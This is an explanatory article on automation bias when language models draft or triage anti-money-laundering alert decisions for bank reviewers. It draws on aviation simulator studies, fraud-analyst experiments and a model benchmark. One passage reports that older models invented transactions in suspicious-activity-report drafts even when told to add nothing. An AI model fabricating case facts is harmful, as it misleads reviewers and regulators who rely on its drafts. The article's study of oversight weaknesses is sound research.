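# Automation bias when language models assist compliance and oversight staff

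## How alert review works and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other available information contradicts it. The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits, and it now matters to banks and other institutions where a language model (a program that reads and writes text, like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude) sorts cases or drafts decisions for staff to approve. The institution relies on that approval as a safeguard, but it works only if the person approving would notice a bad draft.

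Anti-money-laundering (AML) work shows the problem clearly because staff make many decisions that are hard to check afterwards. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the US in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal, and their staff read far more alerts that never led to a report.

### From a rule to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US law in this field, requires banks to report cash transactions by one person that total more than $10,000 in a business day. Some customers split their deposits to stay under that limit. This is called structuring, and it is a federal crime even if the money was obtained legally, so banks write rules to detect it. *AML Transaction Monitoring* (Holloran, 2026) gives a simplified rule that raises an alert when a customer makes three or more cash deposits of at least $8,000 but under $10,000 within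 ten days. A real bank runs dozens of such rules, including some that flag money that moves in and straight out again, or activity that doesn't fit the customer's occupation.

Suppose a food-truck owner deposits $9,500 on Monday, $9,000 on Wednesday and $8,700 the following Monday. These deposits trigger the rule, which uses only amounts and dates. It can't distinguish a crime from a good week of sales, because the difference depends on the owner's intent.

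A first-line analyst, at the stage banks often call Level 1, opens the alert, pulls the account history and checks the profile the bank recorded when the customer joined. If the deposits fit a cash business with busy weekends, the analyst closes the alert. If the profile describes a salaried office worker, or the money leaves by wire the same afternoon, the analyst escalates the alert into a case for a deeper, Level 2 investigation. The investigator writes up the findings and recommends whether to file a suspicious activity report, or SAR. The findings then typically go to a final decision maker, who may be one person or a committee, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners use. At a small bank, the same employee may do several of these jobs. The finished report, which includes a narrative of what happened and why it looks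 suspicious, goes to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects SARs.

Throughout the review, the bank needs only suspicion of a crime, not proof. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that, under guidance US regulators issued in October 2025, a bank must report possible structuring only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the cash report. The FFIEC manual calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus more on the bank's process than on individual decisions.

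So there are no correct answers to check decisions against, and usually nothing happens that would reveal a mistaken closure. The closure may not leave much of a record either. The regulators wrote in the same guidance that they do not expect banks to document a decision not to file, although Wipfli's *New SAR guidance* points out that past enforcement actions had demanded better records of such decisions.

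Closing an alert is also much less work than filing a SAR. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, banks put the average time to complete one SAR at 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. The banks had an interest in reporting a high number because they were arguing about regulatory burden. Even if the true average is much lower, an analyst with a full queue has a reason to welcome a draft that proposes closing the alert.

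### Where a language model comes in

A model can rank or close alerts, gather evidence, or draft the decision and the reasons for it. Many products do more than one of these, but each task exposes the bank to different mistakes.

Triage means sorting alerts by which need attention and how soon. The software that does it need not be a language model. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. A conventional statistical model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. A language model then turns the ten factors that most affected each score into a short written explanation. The vendor Bretton AI (2026) gives language models a larger role. It advertises AI agents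 (models that carry out a task over many steps using other software) that complete Level 1 reviews and leave Level 2 to people. Depending on how a bank sets this up, an alert that the agents close may never reach a person.

Gathering evidence looks like a more modest use of a model. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that AI agents halve the time it takes to research an alert (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). A person can still make every decision, but from a file that the model assembled. If the model left out an old note on the account, the person will find it only by going back to the bank's own records, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

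In drafting, the model proposes an answer. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) present a prototype that takes in the alert, the customer's profile and the bank's policies, then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the case. It must cite evidence for each main claim and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. They tested it on synthetic data, so its value in a working bank is still unknown. The model's proposed decision on a case is its *verdict*, and the person who must accept, change or reject the model's output is the *reviewer*.

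Models also draft the SAR narrative. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, divide the job among agents that look for types of crime, fetch outside information, write the text and check it against the rules, before an investigator revises the draft. They had first tried giving case data directly to older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. On complicated cases, those models made up transactions and interactions even when explicitly told to add nothing, and correcting the drafts took up all the time that drafting had saved. Newer models probably invent less, but a bank that reports a large time saving from AI drafts should be able to account for the time spent checking them.

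Current models are not yet good enough to do first-line work alone. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports on a December 2026 test of 14 leading models on 79 first-line investigations. To pass an investigation, a model had to make the right escalation decision and leave an accurate, defensible record. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the investigations. The models made the same escalation decision as human analysts 65% of the time, and eight of the 14 missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. Bretton AI, which ran the test, sells AI services to banks and so has a commercial stake in how general-purpose models score.

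For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from errors of judgement, with the data handled correctly. This is the most useful result for anyone designing a review, because a reviewer who checks a draft with this kind of error by comparing its dates and amounts with the account will find everything matches and may approve a wrong verdict.

### The names of the errors

In the food truck example, the draft recommends closing the alert because the deposits look like ordinary takings. But according to a note in the customer's file, the owner sold the truck in March, and the deposits date from June. A reviewer who approves the draft without opening the file, because the drafts are usually fine, shows automation bias.

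*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. A reviewer who opened the account history for every alert in January, but for only one in ten by summer, has become complacent. If the model's verdicts happened to be correct all that time, the change will have caused no errors, and the bank's records will show no trace of it.

An *omission error* means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a model closes a structuring alert, nobody reviews it, and the customer keeps splitting deposits. An institution can build such errors into its process without anyone being careless. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues set the alert threshold so that analysts would have a manageable queue. They estimated from past cases that about one in five true mules would score below it, which they describe as a deliberate trade-off.

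A *commission error* means acting on a system's wrong advice. An example would be a reviewer signing off on the closure of an alert because a draft describes an account as building up savings, when the money leaves as fast as it arrives. Language models do make this kind of mistake. When Zhang and colleagues compared three models for writing explanations, common failures included misinterpreting the ratio of money in to money out and overstating how much a factor had contributed, occasionally tenfold. Minor confusions can also pass without comment. One explanation from the live system says "the entity has been around" for over 32 years and suggests that someone may be misusing established accounts. The bank's data include both the customer's age and the length of the customer's relationship with the bank, and the explanation doesn't make clear which one the 32 years refers to. The analyst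 confirmed that alert, perhaps for good reasons found elsewhere.

A *wrong clearance* is a case that the model proposes to close but that should have been escalated. If a reviewer approves the closure, this is a commission error, because the reviewer acted on bad advice. If the software closes the alert itself and nobody looks, it is an omission error. Both errors benefit the launderer equally, but more careful reading by reviewers can prevent only the commission error.

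*Over-reliance* means following the model when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. An investigator over-relies if they remember a company as a front from an earlier case, read a draft that explains payments to it as rent, and sign anyway. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring the model when it is right. For example, a reviewer who caught the model in a silly mistake last week now rejects its sound recommendation to escalate an alert, and closes the alert instead.

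These terms overlap but aren't interchangeable. Suppose no record available to the reviewer showed that the owner had sold the truck. A reviewer who checked everything and agreed with the draft would still have made a commission error, but not because of automation bias, since the reviewer had no contrary information to neglect. If the reviewer would have closed the alert unaided, the error wouldn't be over-reliance either, since working alone would have produced no better result.

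### When agreeing with the model is reasonable

If a model is usually better than its reviewer, a reviewer who accepted its every verdict would make fewer mistakes on average than one who decided every case alone. The *overturn rate*, the share of the model's verdicts that reviewers reverse, is therefore a poor measure of automation bias on its own. A low rate could come from careful people checking an excellent model or from people who click "approve" without reading.

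The same difficulty affects some of the most encouraging results from systems in use. Analysts at OCBC confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as mules, against 61% under the old rules. Better targeting probably explains much of the rise. But the analysts could see the system's explanations when they made their decisions, and Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that the explanations "may influence analyst judgment". We can't tell from the percentages how much of the rise comes from more accurate alerts and how much from analysts agreeing more readily.

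Automation bias differs from reasonable trust in how reviewers respond when available evidence contradicts the model. A careful reviewer should agree with the model less often in these cases, while a biased reviewer will agree almost as often as usual. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, similarly argues that success in compliance work generally depends increasingly on recognising when not to trust the machine's output. US examiners following the FFIEC procedures already check for something similar, namely whether a bank's filing decisions take proper account of all available customer information.

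Looking for exceptions can do harm if the model is better than its reviewers, because they will also reverse verdicts that were right. The risk depends on whether reviewers have information or experience the model lacks, such as a note it never retrieved or familiarity with a kind of scheme it handles badly. If they have neither, and can't pick out its errors better than chance, the review adds work but no safety, and telling them to be more sceptical won't help. A single missed error doesn't prove bias, because nobody can check everything, and how much checking is enough depends on how much harm a miss would do.

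### When nearly every alert is innocent

The *base rate* is the share of cases that are truly suspicious or dangerous, and it is low in ordinary transaction monitoring. The vendor Napier AI cites a US government audit report in which one large community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs. A larger survey, Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, counted roughly 16 million alerts and over 640,000 SARs at the participating banks in 2017. That is roughly one SAR for every 25 alerts, but the ratio is imprecise because SARs can also start from an employee's tip or a police inquiry. Industry estimates of false alarms range from 85 to 95% of alerts, though Holloran cautions that these estimates come mostly from vendors and consultants.

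None of these figures measures the base rate exactly, because a filed report records a suspicion that may be mistaken, and the counts leave out whatever the reviewers missed. Still, most alerts are clearly false alarms. Laundering is rare among customers, so even an accurate rule flags mostly innocent people. Banks also deliberately set their rules to flag too much, since a fine for missing a launderer can be far larger than the cost of reading extra alerts.

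This means that "close" is nearly always the correct answer for a person reviewing a model's verdicts. Someone at that community bank who closed every alert unread would have matched the bank's final decision in all but nine of about 7,000 cases. A model that always answered "close" would have done equally well, which is a reason to ask how a vendor arrived at any claim of high accuracy. If a manager judged reviewers by accuracy and speed, a careless reviewer would appear almost as accurate as a careful one, and faster.

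Reviewers learn little from the work. They can open files for weeks without changing a decision, and each uneventful approval makes the next check feel less necessary. A wrong clearance looks like the hundreds of correct ones before it, and may well contain the same sentence about a cash business and a busy weekend.

A bank can change a low base rate by changing which cases it sends to reviewers. At OCBC the statistical model had already removed most of the innocent customers, so the nearly automatic answer was "confirm". Careless review would be just as hard to spot in that queue, but it would harm innocent customers by wrongly treating them as mules.

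## What aviation research found about trusting automated aids

Banks struggle to measure careless review because nobody knows the right answer to most alerts. Aviation researchers can avoid this problem by using flight simulators, where they choose when the automation fails and count how often people notice. Experiments of this kind produced the first good measurements of automation bias in the 1990s.

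### The engine fire that wasn't there

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, where computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated routes on which the automation sometimes missed a problem or gave a false alarm. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known of these events, in which the alerting display falsely indicated an engine fire on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded the pilots during preparation of five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

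On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure but didn't follow it, so another lesson on what the indicators mean would have taught them nothing new.

This was one event, and a pilot without the display could never have received the false message, so there is no unaided error rate to compare it with. An older simulator study came closer to a comparison by having crews handle an engine problem with either a paper checklist or an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's state. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite its finding that 75% of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper one.

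### Better overall, worse when the aid was wrong

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people who had an automated aid with people who didn't. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. Those students knew that the gauges and the map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

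The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. On six it gave no prompt although the gauges or map called for a response, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). These omission errors were over-reliance in the strict sense, since students without the aid did far better.

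The wrong instructions caused even more errors. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students could have avoided each error by glancing at a gauge on the same screen.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, because the aid was right so often that its help outweighed the harm. These totals are a fair measure of whether the aid was worth having only if all errors are equally serious. The simulator scored them equally, but a bank would treat a wrong clearance as worse than an unnecessary escalation, since the escalation wastes an hour or two while the clearance may let a launderer carry on for years.

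The aid was right on 88% of events, and the students who supervised it were right on almost exactly 88%. They caught some of its mistakes but added about as many of their own, so their supervision added almost no accuracy beyond what the aid achieved alone.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable both at announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but on average they put both figures at about 82%. They still made errors by relying on it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. It is useful for a bank to tell reviewers that its model is wrong one time in ten, but on this evidence it shouldn't expect the number alone to make them check.

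### Steady automation and complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied reduced monitoring in two experiments with 40 people in total. Participants flew a simulation in which they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the system gauges and corrected faults. They had to catch any faults the software missed. The software caught a constant share of faults for some participants and switched between poor and good performance every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with steady software were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose software varied.

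*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the design with 24 of these adults or a similar group. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the better version of the software caught 14 and the worse version nine. Participants whose software alternated between the two versions were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those who kept one version stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The participants who had kept one version then improved, but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

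Whether the steady software was good or bad made no significant difference. People who had to step in seven times every ten minutes were not reliably more alert than people who had to step in twice. Each of those subgroups had only six members, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But the result counts against the assumption that reviewers will become careful by themselves if a model makes enough mistakes. The researchers thought that people judge a machine early and don't revise that judgement if the machine behaves consistently.

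In the second experiment, people had no task except monitoring. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability was constant. In these experiments, people became complacent only when other tasks competed for their time.

### An account based on attention

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. People with several tasks can't watch everything, so they look where looking seems most useful. When an aid is usually right, the task it handles seems the safest to neglect. If the aid then fails to warn of a fault, someone who has stopped checking the gauges misses it, which is an omission error. If the aid gives a wrong instruction, the same person follows it without checking and makes a commission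 error.

In their model, how far attention drifts depends on the person, the workload and the automation itself, including how reliable and consistent it is. The drift can also reinforce itself, because each skipped check that does no visible harm makes the next one easier to skip. A failure that the person notices counteracts the drift.

Attention here means taking in the evidence as well as looking at it. A reviewer can open the account history, scroll through it and absorb nothing. A reviewer can also see the contradiction and decide that the machine must be right. Inattention explains this second case less well, because the reviewer looked at the evidence but gave it too little weight. Putting the account history next to the draft may help someone who wouldn't have opened it, but it does little for someone who has read it and defers anyway.

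### What happened when researchers tried to fix it

Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on errors. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same pattern in parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. But the feeling may not have caused the extra checking, because conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

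Students did better when experimenters held them accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that students made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among students held accountable.

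One plausible reason for the difference is that professional pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction adds little, whereas a student earning course credit starts with almost no sense of responsibility. If so, compliance staff who already sign their decisions are probably more like the pilots.

Skitka also tested training, reminders and a second crew member in a single experiment with 144 students. Half the crews were pairs and half were students working alone, and each crew again had six chances to make each kind of error. One group learned that they could check the aid against the gauges, and another that they must. A third also learned about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" attached to every instruction from the aid.

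Explaining the errors to students was the only intervention that reduced commission errors. Students who received the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. Students ordered to verify followed an average of 3.31, which was not detectably different from the ordinary group. The on-screen reminder had no detectable effect. No intervention reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 of six. In their journal article on crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

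A short talk that reduces automation bias by about a third is worth giving. Still, the trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions, minutes after someone had warned them about that mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which is consistent with this result if "prevent" means eliminate rather than reduce. The experiment was too short to show whether the benefit would last until the following week.

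The second crew member's failure to reduce errors is harder to accept, because so many institutions rely on a second person to catch mistakes. Pairs of students missed as many events as students working alone and followed as many wrong instructions, even though both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring. One flew while the other worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment might have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected the large one expected from two independent observers.

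The two crew members probably weren't independent, since both had the same aid and each could assume that the other was watching. Skitka points to older research on "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one of those studies, people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. An aid may have a similar effect because it can seem like another colleague who has the job covered.

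### What automation leaves people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a decade before most of these experiments. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The rest tends to be the hardest part of the job, which is noticing that the system has gone wrong and taking over. The paper was mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed on to deal with anything unusual.

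Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare operators to take over from the machine. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing what happens. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be close to a beginner at running it, just when the situation calls for unusual skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running them manually, which their successors would never have learned. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point four decades later, arguing that someone without the skill to do the work wouldn't know what to look for when monitoring it.

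Even a skilled monitor faces a second problem: a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why anyone should accept it when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The operator can only check whether the computer's decision looks acceptable in general terms, and a reviewer with five minutes to check a tidy draft does roughly the same.

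Some of the remedies that companies tried had the same weaknesses in 1983 as they do now. Operators were often made to keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer can likewise type a sentence of rationale without noticing what it says. Deliberately raising the computer's failure rate would keep operators busier, but they would then stop trusting it. Bainbridge preferred to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or at least practise on a simulator. She also wanted computers to reach decisions by methods a person could follow, even if those methods were less efficient. The most successful systems might need the largest training budgets, because their operators would get the least practice.

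*Ironies of Automation* draws on cases and other people's studies, with no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence concerns manual control, which matters little at a desk. Its argument about knowledge applies more directly. Where AI agents complete the whole Level 1 review, as in the product Bretton AI sells, investigators see only what the agents pass on. Investigators who came up through Level 1 have read thousands of ordinary accounts and know what a food truck's takings look like in a good month. Those who join later will have to recognise abnormal accounts without that background. Where the model only drafts, reviewers still see every kind of case, so they should lose this knowledge more slowly. But because they are practising approval, they may get good at approving drafts while their investigation skills decline.

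### From the cockpit to the compliance desk

The most worrying results for compliance are those where people failed to make an easy check. A student could disprove a wrong instruction in a second by looking at a gauge they knew to be accurate. If people skip a check that quick, there is little reason to expect reviewers to make one that may take 20 minutes in the bank's records and still leave them unsure, because no record shows why a customer split a deposit.

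Cockpit instruments work independently of the automated aid, whereas a compliance model often assembles the evidence for its own conclusion. If the model leaves something out, the file will support the conclusion, but both will be misleading. The aviation experiments did not measure how often people would go back to the underlying records, because participants never needed to.

Pilots and reviewers also get different feedback. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine on a real flight will normally find out soon, while a reviewer who approves a wrong clearance may never hear about it. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, attention recovers only after a person notices a failure, so a reviewer without feedback can become much less attentive. The experiments are still relevant to reviewers because the participants had a similar lack of feedback. In both sets of gauge experiments, a fault that the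 participant missed disappeared by itself after about ten seconds, and complacency appeared within 20 minutes. But the sessions added up to two hours at most, so they don't show how far attention declines after months of rare errors that nobody notices.

Pilots also have a personal stake in catching errors because they are on board the aircraft, while a compliance reviewer suffers no direct harm when a stranger launders money. This difference probably makes automation bias worse in compliance, but the experiments can't confirm it because they used simulators, where no one's life was at risk. They do suggest that it matters what people are held accountable for. If a bank requires a signature on every closure but judges staff by how many alerts they close, its reviewers are in practice accountable for speed.

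*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* tested student pilots with a display that warned of conflicting air traffic, and found that they complied less as false alerts became more common. In the cockpit, distrust of alarms makes people slower to follow a bad instruction. Compliance staff also see false alarms all day, which makes them sceptical of the rule that raised the alert. If a model then wrongly proposes closing an alert, they accept the proposal more quickly because they already doubt the alert.

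This also raises a doubt about training people about the bias, the one remedy that worked. The engine-fire message prompted pilots to act, whereas a wrong clearance indicates that no action is needed. Approving it is a commission error, but to the reviewer it may feel much more like the unannounced gauge events, where the aid gave no prompt and people failed to act. Training had no effect on those. None of these experiments tested advice to do nothing, so a bank that relies on training should check whether it makes reviewers less likely to approve wrong clearances.

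The finding that complacency depends on competing tasks is the least likely to carry over unchanged. Students had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge while steering with a joystick. A reviewer's main job is reading alerts, and they can keep one open for as long as it takes. In an office with a short queue, reviewers are comparable to the participants who only had to monitor, and who did it very well. When 80 more alerts are waiting, the next case competes with the current one much as the joystick competed with the gauges, so a manager who wants the benefit of single-task monitoring has to leave enough time for it.

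It is also unclear what "steady" would mean for a language model. The simulated software got better or worse every ten minutes, whereas a model's performance is more likely to vary by type of case. It might be good at reviewing cash deposits and poor at reviewing trade finance, for example. A reviewer might learn this pattern and watch the weak area closely, or might form a favourable impression from the common cases and apply it to everything.

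Unlike cockpit aids, which gave short messages, language models give reasons. Written reasons could help a reviewer find the faulty step, or they could make a wrong verdict more persuasive than a warning light. Aviation research can't determine which effect to expect. Experiments with physicians who received wrong advice from a language model are a better guide.

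## Anti-money-laundering reviewers: the evidence and the legal duty

An experimenter could test whether compliance staff defer too much to a model by giving working AML analysts some wrong verdicts and counting how many they approve. The studies of AML and fraud staff discussed here don't do this. They measure how fast and accurately people work with a model, or ask people what they rely on. A recent benchmark measures how often models get such cases wrong, but without a reviewer. Even without such evidence, the EU will require the makers of some AI systems, from December 2027, to help the people overseeing those systems stay aware of automation bias.

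### Where the 90% figure comes from

The usual argument for automating alert review is that over 90% of alerts are false. The best source for this figure is the Bank Policy Institute's survey, which used counts of alerts instead of estimates. Its 2017 totals imply that about 96% of alerts ended without a report. Some academic papers give 95 to 98%, citing a 2021 report by Lannoo and Parlour for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank.

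The survey counted reviewers' decisions, so every alert they wrongly cleared was recorded as a false alarm, which makes the rules seem more oversensitive than they are. If reviewers began approving closures they would once have questioned, the measured false-alarm rate would rise, and the bank's case for automation would seem even stronger. The figure is good evidence that most alerts are false alarms, but a bank can't use it to judge how good its reviewers are.

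### What AML specialists say they rely on

Researchers used 23 LinkedIn groups to poll 1,497 people who assess money-laundering risk, and then interviewed nine of them. Each poll had one question and between 250 and 576 respondents. When asked what most influences the quality of a risk decision, 54% chose their organisation's policy. In another poll, on how best to judge whether a transaction is as risky as it seems, 47% chose complying with regulation and 40% chose complying with internal policy. Few chose previous decisions or anything else. Among people with more than ten years' experience, internal policy was the most popular answer.

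The researchers concluded that specialists often rely heavily on their organisation's risk framework, sometimes at the expense of their own judgement. One interviewee described being satisfied "when you have ticked all the boxes". But the study collected opinions from volunteers on a social network and did not observe them deciding cases. It asked no questions about AI, and following policy is also part of bank employees' jobs.

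The finding matters because a bank can make a model part of its policy. Once the written procedure includes reviewing the model's verdict, an analyst who agrees with the verdict is following the procedure, while one who overturns it may have to explain a departure. People who already look to the framework for the right answer would probably be more comfortable agreeing.

Several specialists also said in the interviews that they report transactions they don't fully understand, even without a clear link to laundering, because they feel safer with the regulator that way. This produces a lot of poor reports, but it also protects against wrong clearances. A model that drafts a persuasive reason for closing an alert could weaken that protection, because the analyst can point to that reason if the closure turns out to be a mistake.

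### Fraud analysts who saw a model's score

Card fraud is easier to study than money laundering because the real owner of a stolen card usually disputes the charge, so a merchant can find out which payments were fraudulent. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used such records to test three professional fraud analysts reviewing an online retailer's payments. A statistical model, not a language model, had given each payment a risk score. The analysts reviewed only payments with middling scores, where its prediction was uncertain.

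At first they saw only the details of the payment and its history. Next they also saw the score, and finally they also saw a list of the six factors that had affected the score most. The lists came from three common methods, used in turn.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, then ran a more realistic version of the experiment with the same three analysts. Fraudulent payments made up 15% of the sample, which was the true rate, instead of half as in the first experiment. Analysts could also escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they normally could, and each condition used 500 payments instead of 200 or 300.

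| Experiment | What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues, 50% fraud | Data only | 62% | 36% | 60 |
| | Data and score | 51% | 25% | 45 |
| | Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 43–50 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues, 15% fraud | Data only | 77% | 49% | 79 |
| | Data and score | 82% | 49% | 51 |
| | Data, score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 |

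In the first experiment, analysts worked faster with the score, but their accuracy fell to about chance, a drop that was only marginally significant. Automation bias could explain the drop, but if all three analysts had deferred to the same score, they should have agreed with each other more. They agreed less, on 63% of the payments they all reviewed, compared with 77% before. This makes automation bias a doubtful explanation, although the shared set was small and the fall in agreement may be noise. Accuracy may also have fallen because scores in the uncertain range carry little information, or because analysts used to mostly honest customers were suddenly given a queue that was half fraud.

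The second experiment reversed the result. The score raised accuracy by nearly six percentage points and saved a third of the time, but the analysts caught no more fraud than before. Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from blocking fewer honest customers. Since 15% of the payments were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every payment unread would have been right about 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition.

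Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore preferred a measure based on money, in which missing a fraud costs nearly four times as much as blocking an honest purchase of the same value. By that measure the score made no significant difference. An AML team that reports better accuracy after introducing a model likewise needs to say how many of the truly suspicious cases its people caught before and after.

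The score also made analysts less likely to ask for help. They escalated 5.9% of payments without it and 2.2% with it, and the share of decisions they said they were sure of doubled from 12% to 24%. They caught no more fraud with the score, though it may have resolved real doubts. A similar change would be more worrying in AML, where escalation is the correct response to a suspicious alert.

Adding explanations made analysts slower and even more confident than the score alone did, without improving their decisions. The researchers also tried sham explanations, some listing factors at random and others listing irrelevant ones such as the seconds on a payment's timestamp. The analysts noticed that something was wrong and rated the information much worse, but their overall performance was similar to that with genuine explanations. They caught a smaller share of the fraud with every kind of explanation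 than with the score alone, and the smallest share, 30%, with the irrelevant ones. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so this may be partly chance, and the researchers found no significant difference between genuine explanations and none. A bank should still want evidence before it assumes that showing reviewers the model's reasons will help them catch the model's mistakes.

The second experiment is the better guide to ordinary work, but the main results of both combine payments where the score pointed to the right decision with payments where it misled. Over-reliance concerns only the misleading scores, and the combined average can improve while people become worse at resisting bad advice. Both experiments also used the same three people, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the changes. In addition, a score in the uncertain range is much weaker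 advice than a paragraph that recommends closing the case.

### AML staff with a language model

In a master's dissertation, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) tested AML staff with a language model. The 52 participants, employees of a bank in the country of Georgia, each completed four tasks, two with an AI chatbot and two without. They reviewed a contract in Slovak, summarised a company from a Russian document, searched for bad press about a company and checked the background of someone who wanted to open an account. Half the staff used AI for the first and third tasks, and the other half for the second and fourth, so that differences in task difficulty wouldn't favour either method.

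With AI, the average time per task fell from 28.5 minutes to 13.8, accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, and the corrections needed fell from 1.2 per task to 0.7. The time saving is too large to dismiss, though two of the four tasks involved foreign-language documents, where a language model has an obvious advantage. The gain in accuracy is small. The dissertation's abstract describes a different design, with five tasks and a separate group working without AI, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with some caution.

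Staff in these tasks had a chatbot to help them produce an answer, whereas a reviewer triaging alerts receives a verdict and must decide whether to accept it. Accuracy measured how complete and correct the finished work was. The reported results don't separate errors the chatbot introduced from errors staff made themselves, or show how often staff caught the chatbot's mistakes. Staff could therefore have over-relied on the chatbot a good deal even though accuracy rose from 78% to 84%. The students in Skitka's flight simulator likewise did better overall with an aid, even though they mostly followed its wrong instructions.

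Staff who took longer tended to be more accurate when they used AI, with a correlation of 0.44, but this link was weak without AI. The slower staff may have been more accurate because they checked the chatbot's work. The same pattern would also appear without checking if the tasks that took longer suited the chatbot better.

So the experiment supports the claim that AI can speed up document work in an AML department. Neither it nor the fraud experiments support the claim that AML staff reliably catch a model's wrong verdicts. A bank that claims its staff do so needs evidence from its own reviewers.

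### How often the models are wrong

How much over-reliance harms a bank depends partly on how often the model is wrong. The best current figures come from L1 AML Bench, a December 2026 test in which Gemini 4 Argon came first, passing 43% of investigations. According to Randall, the next best were Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%).

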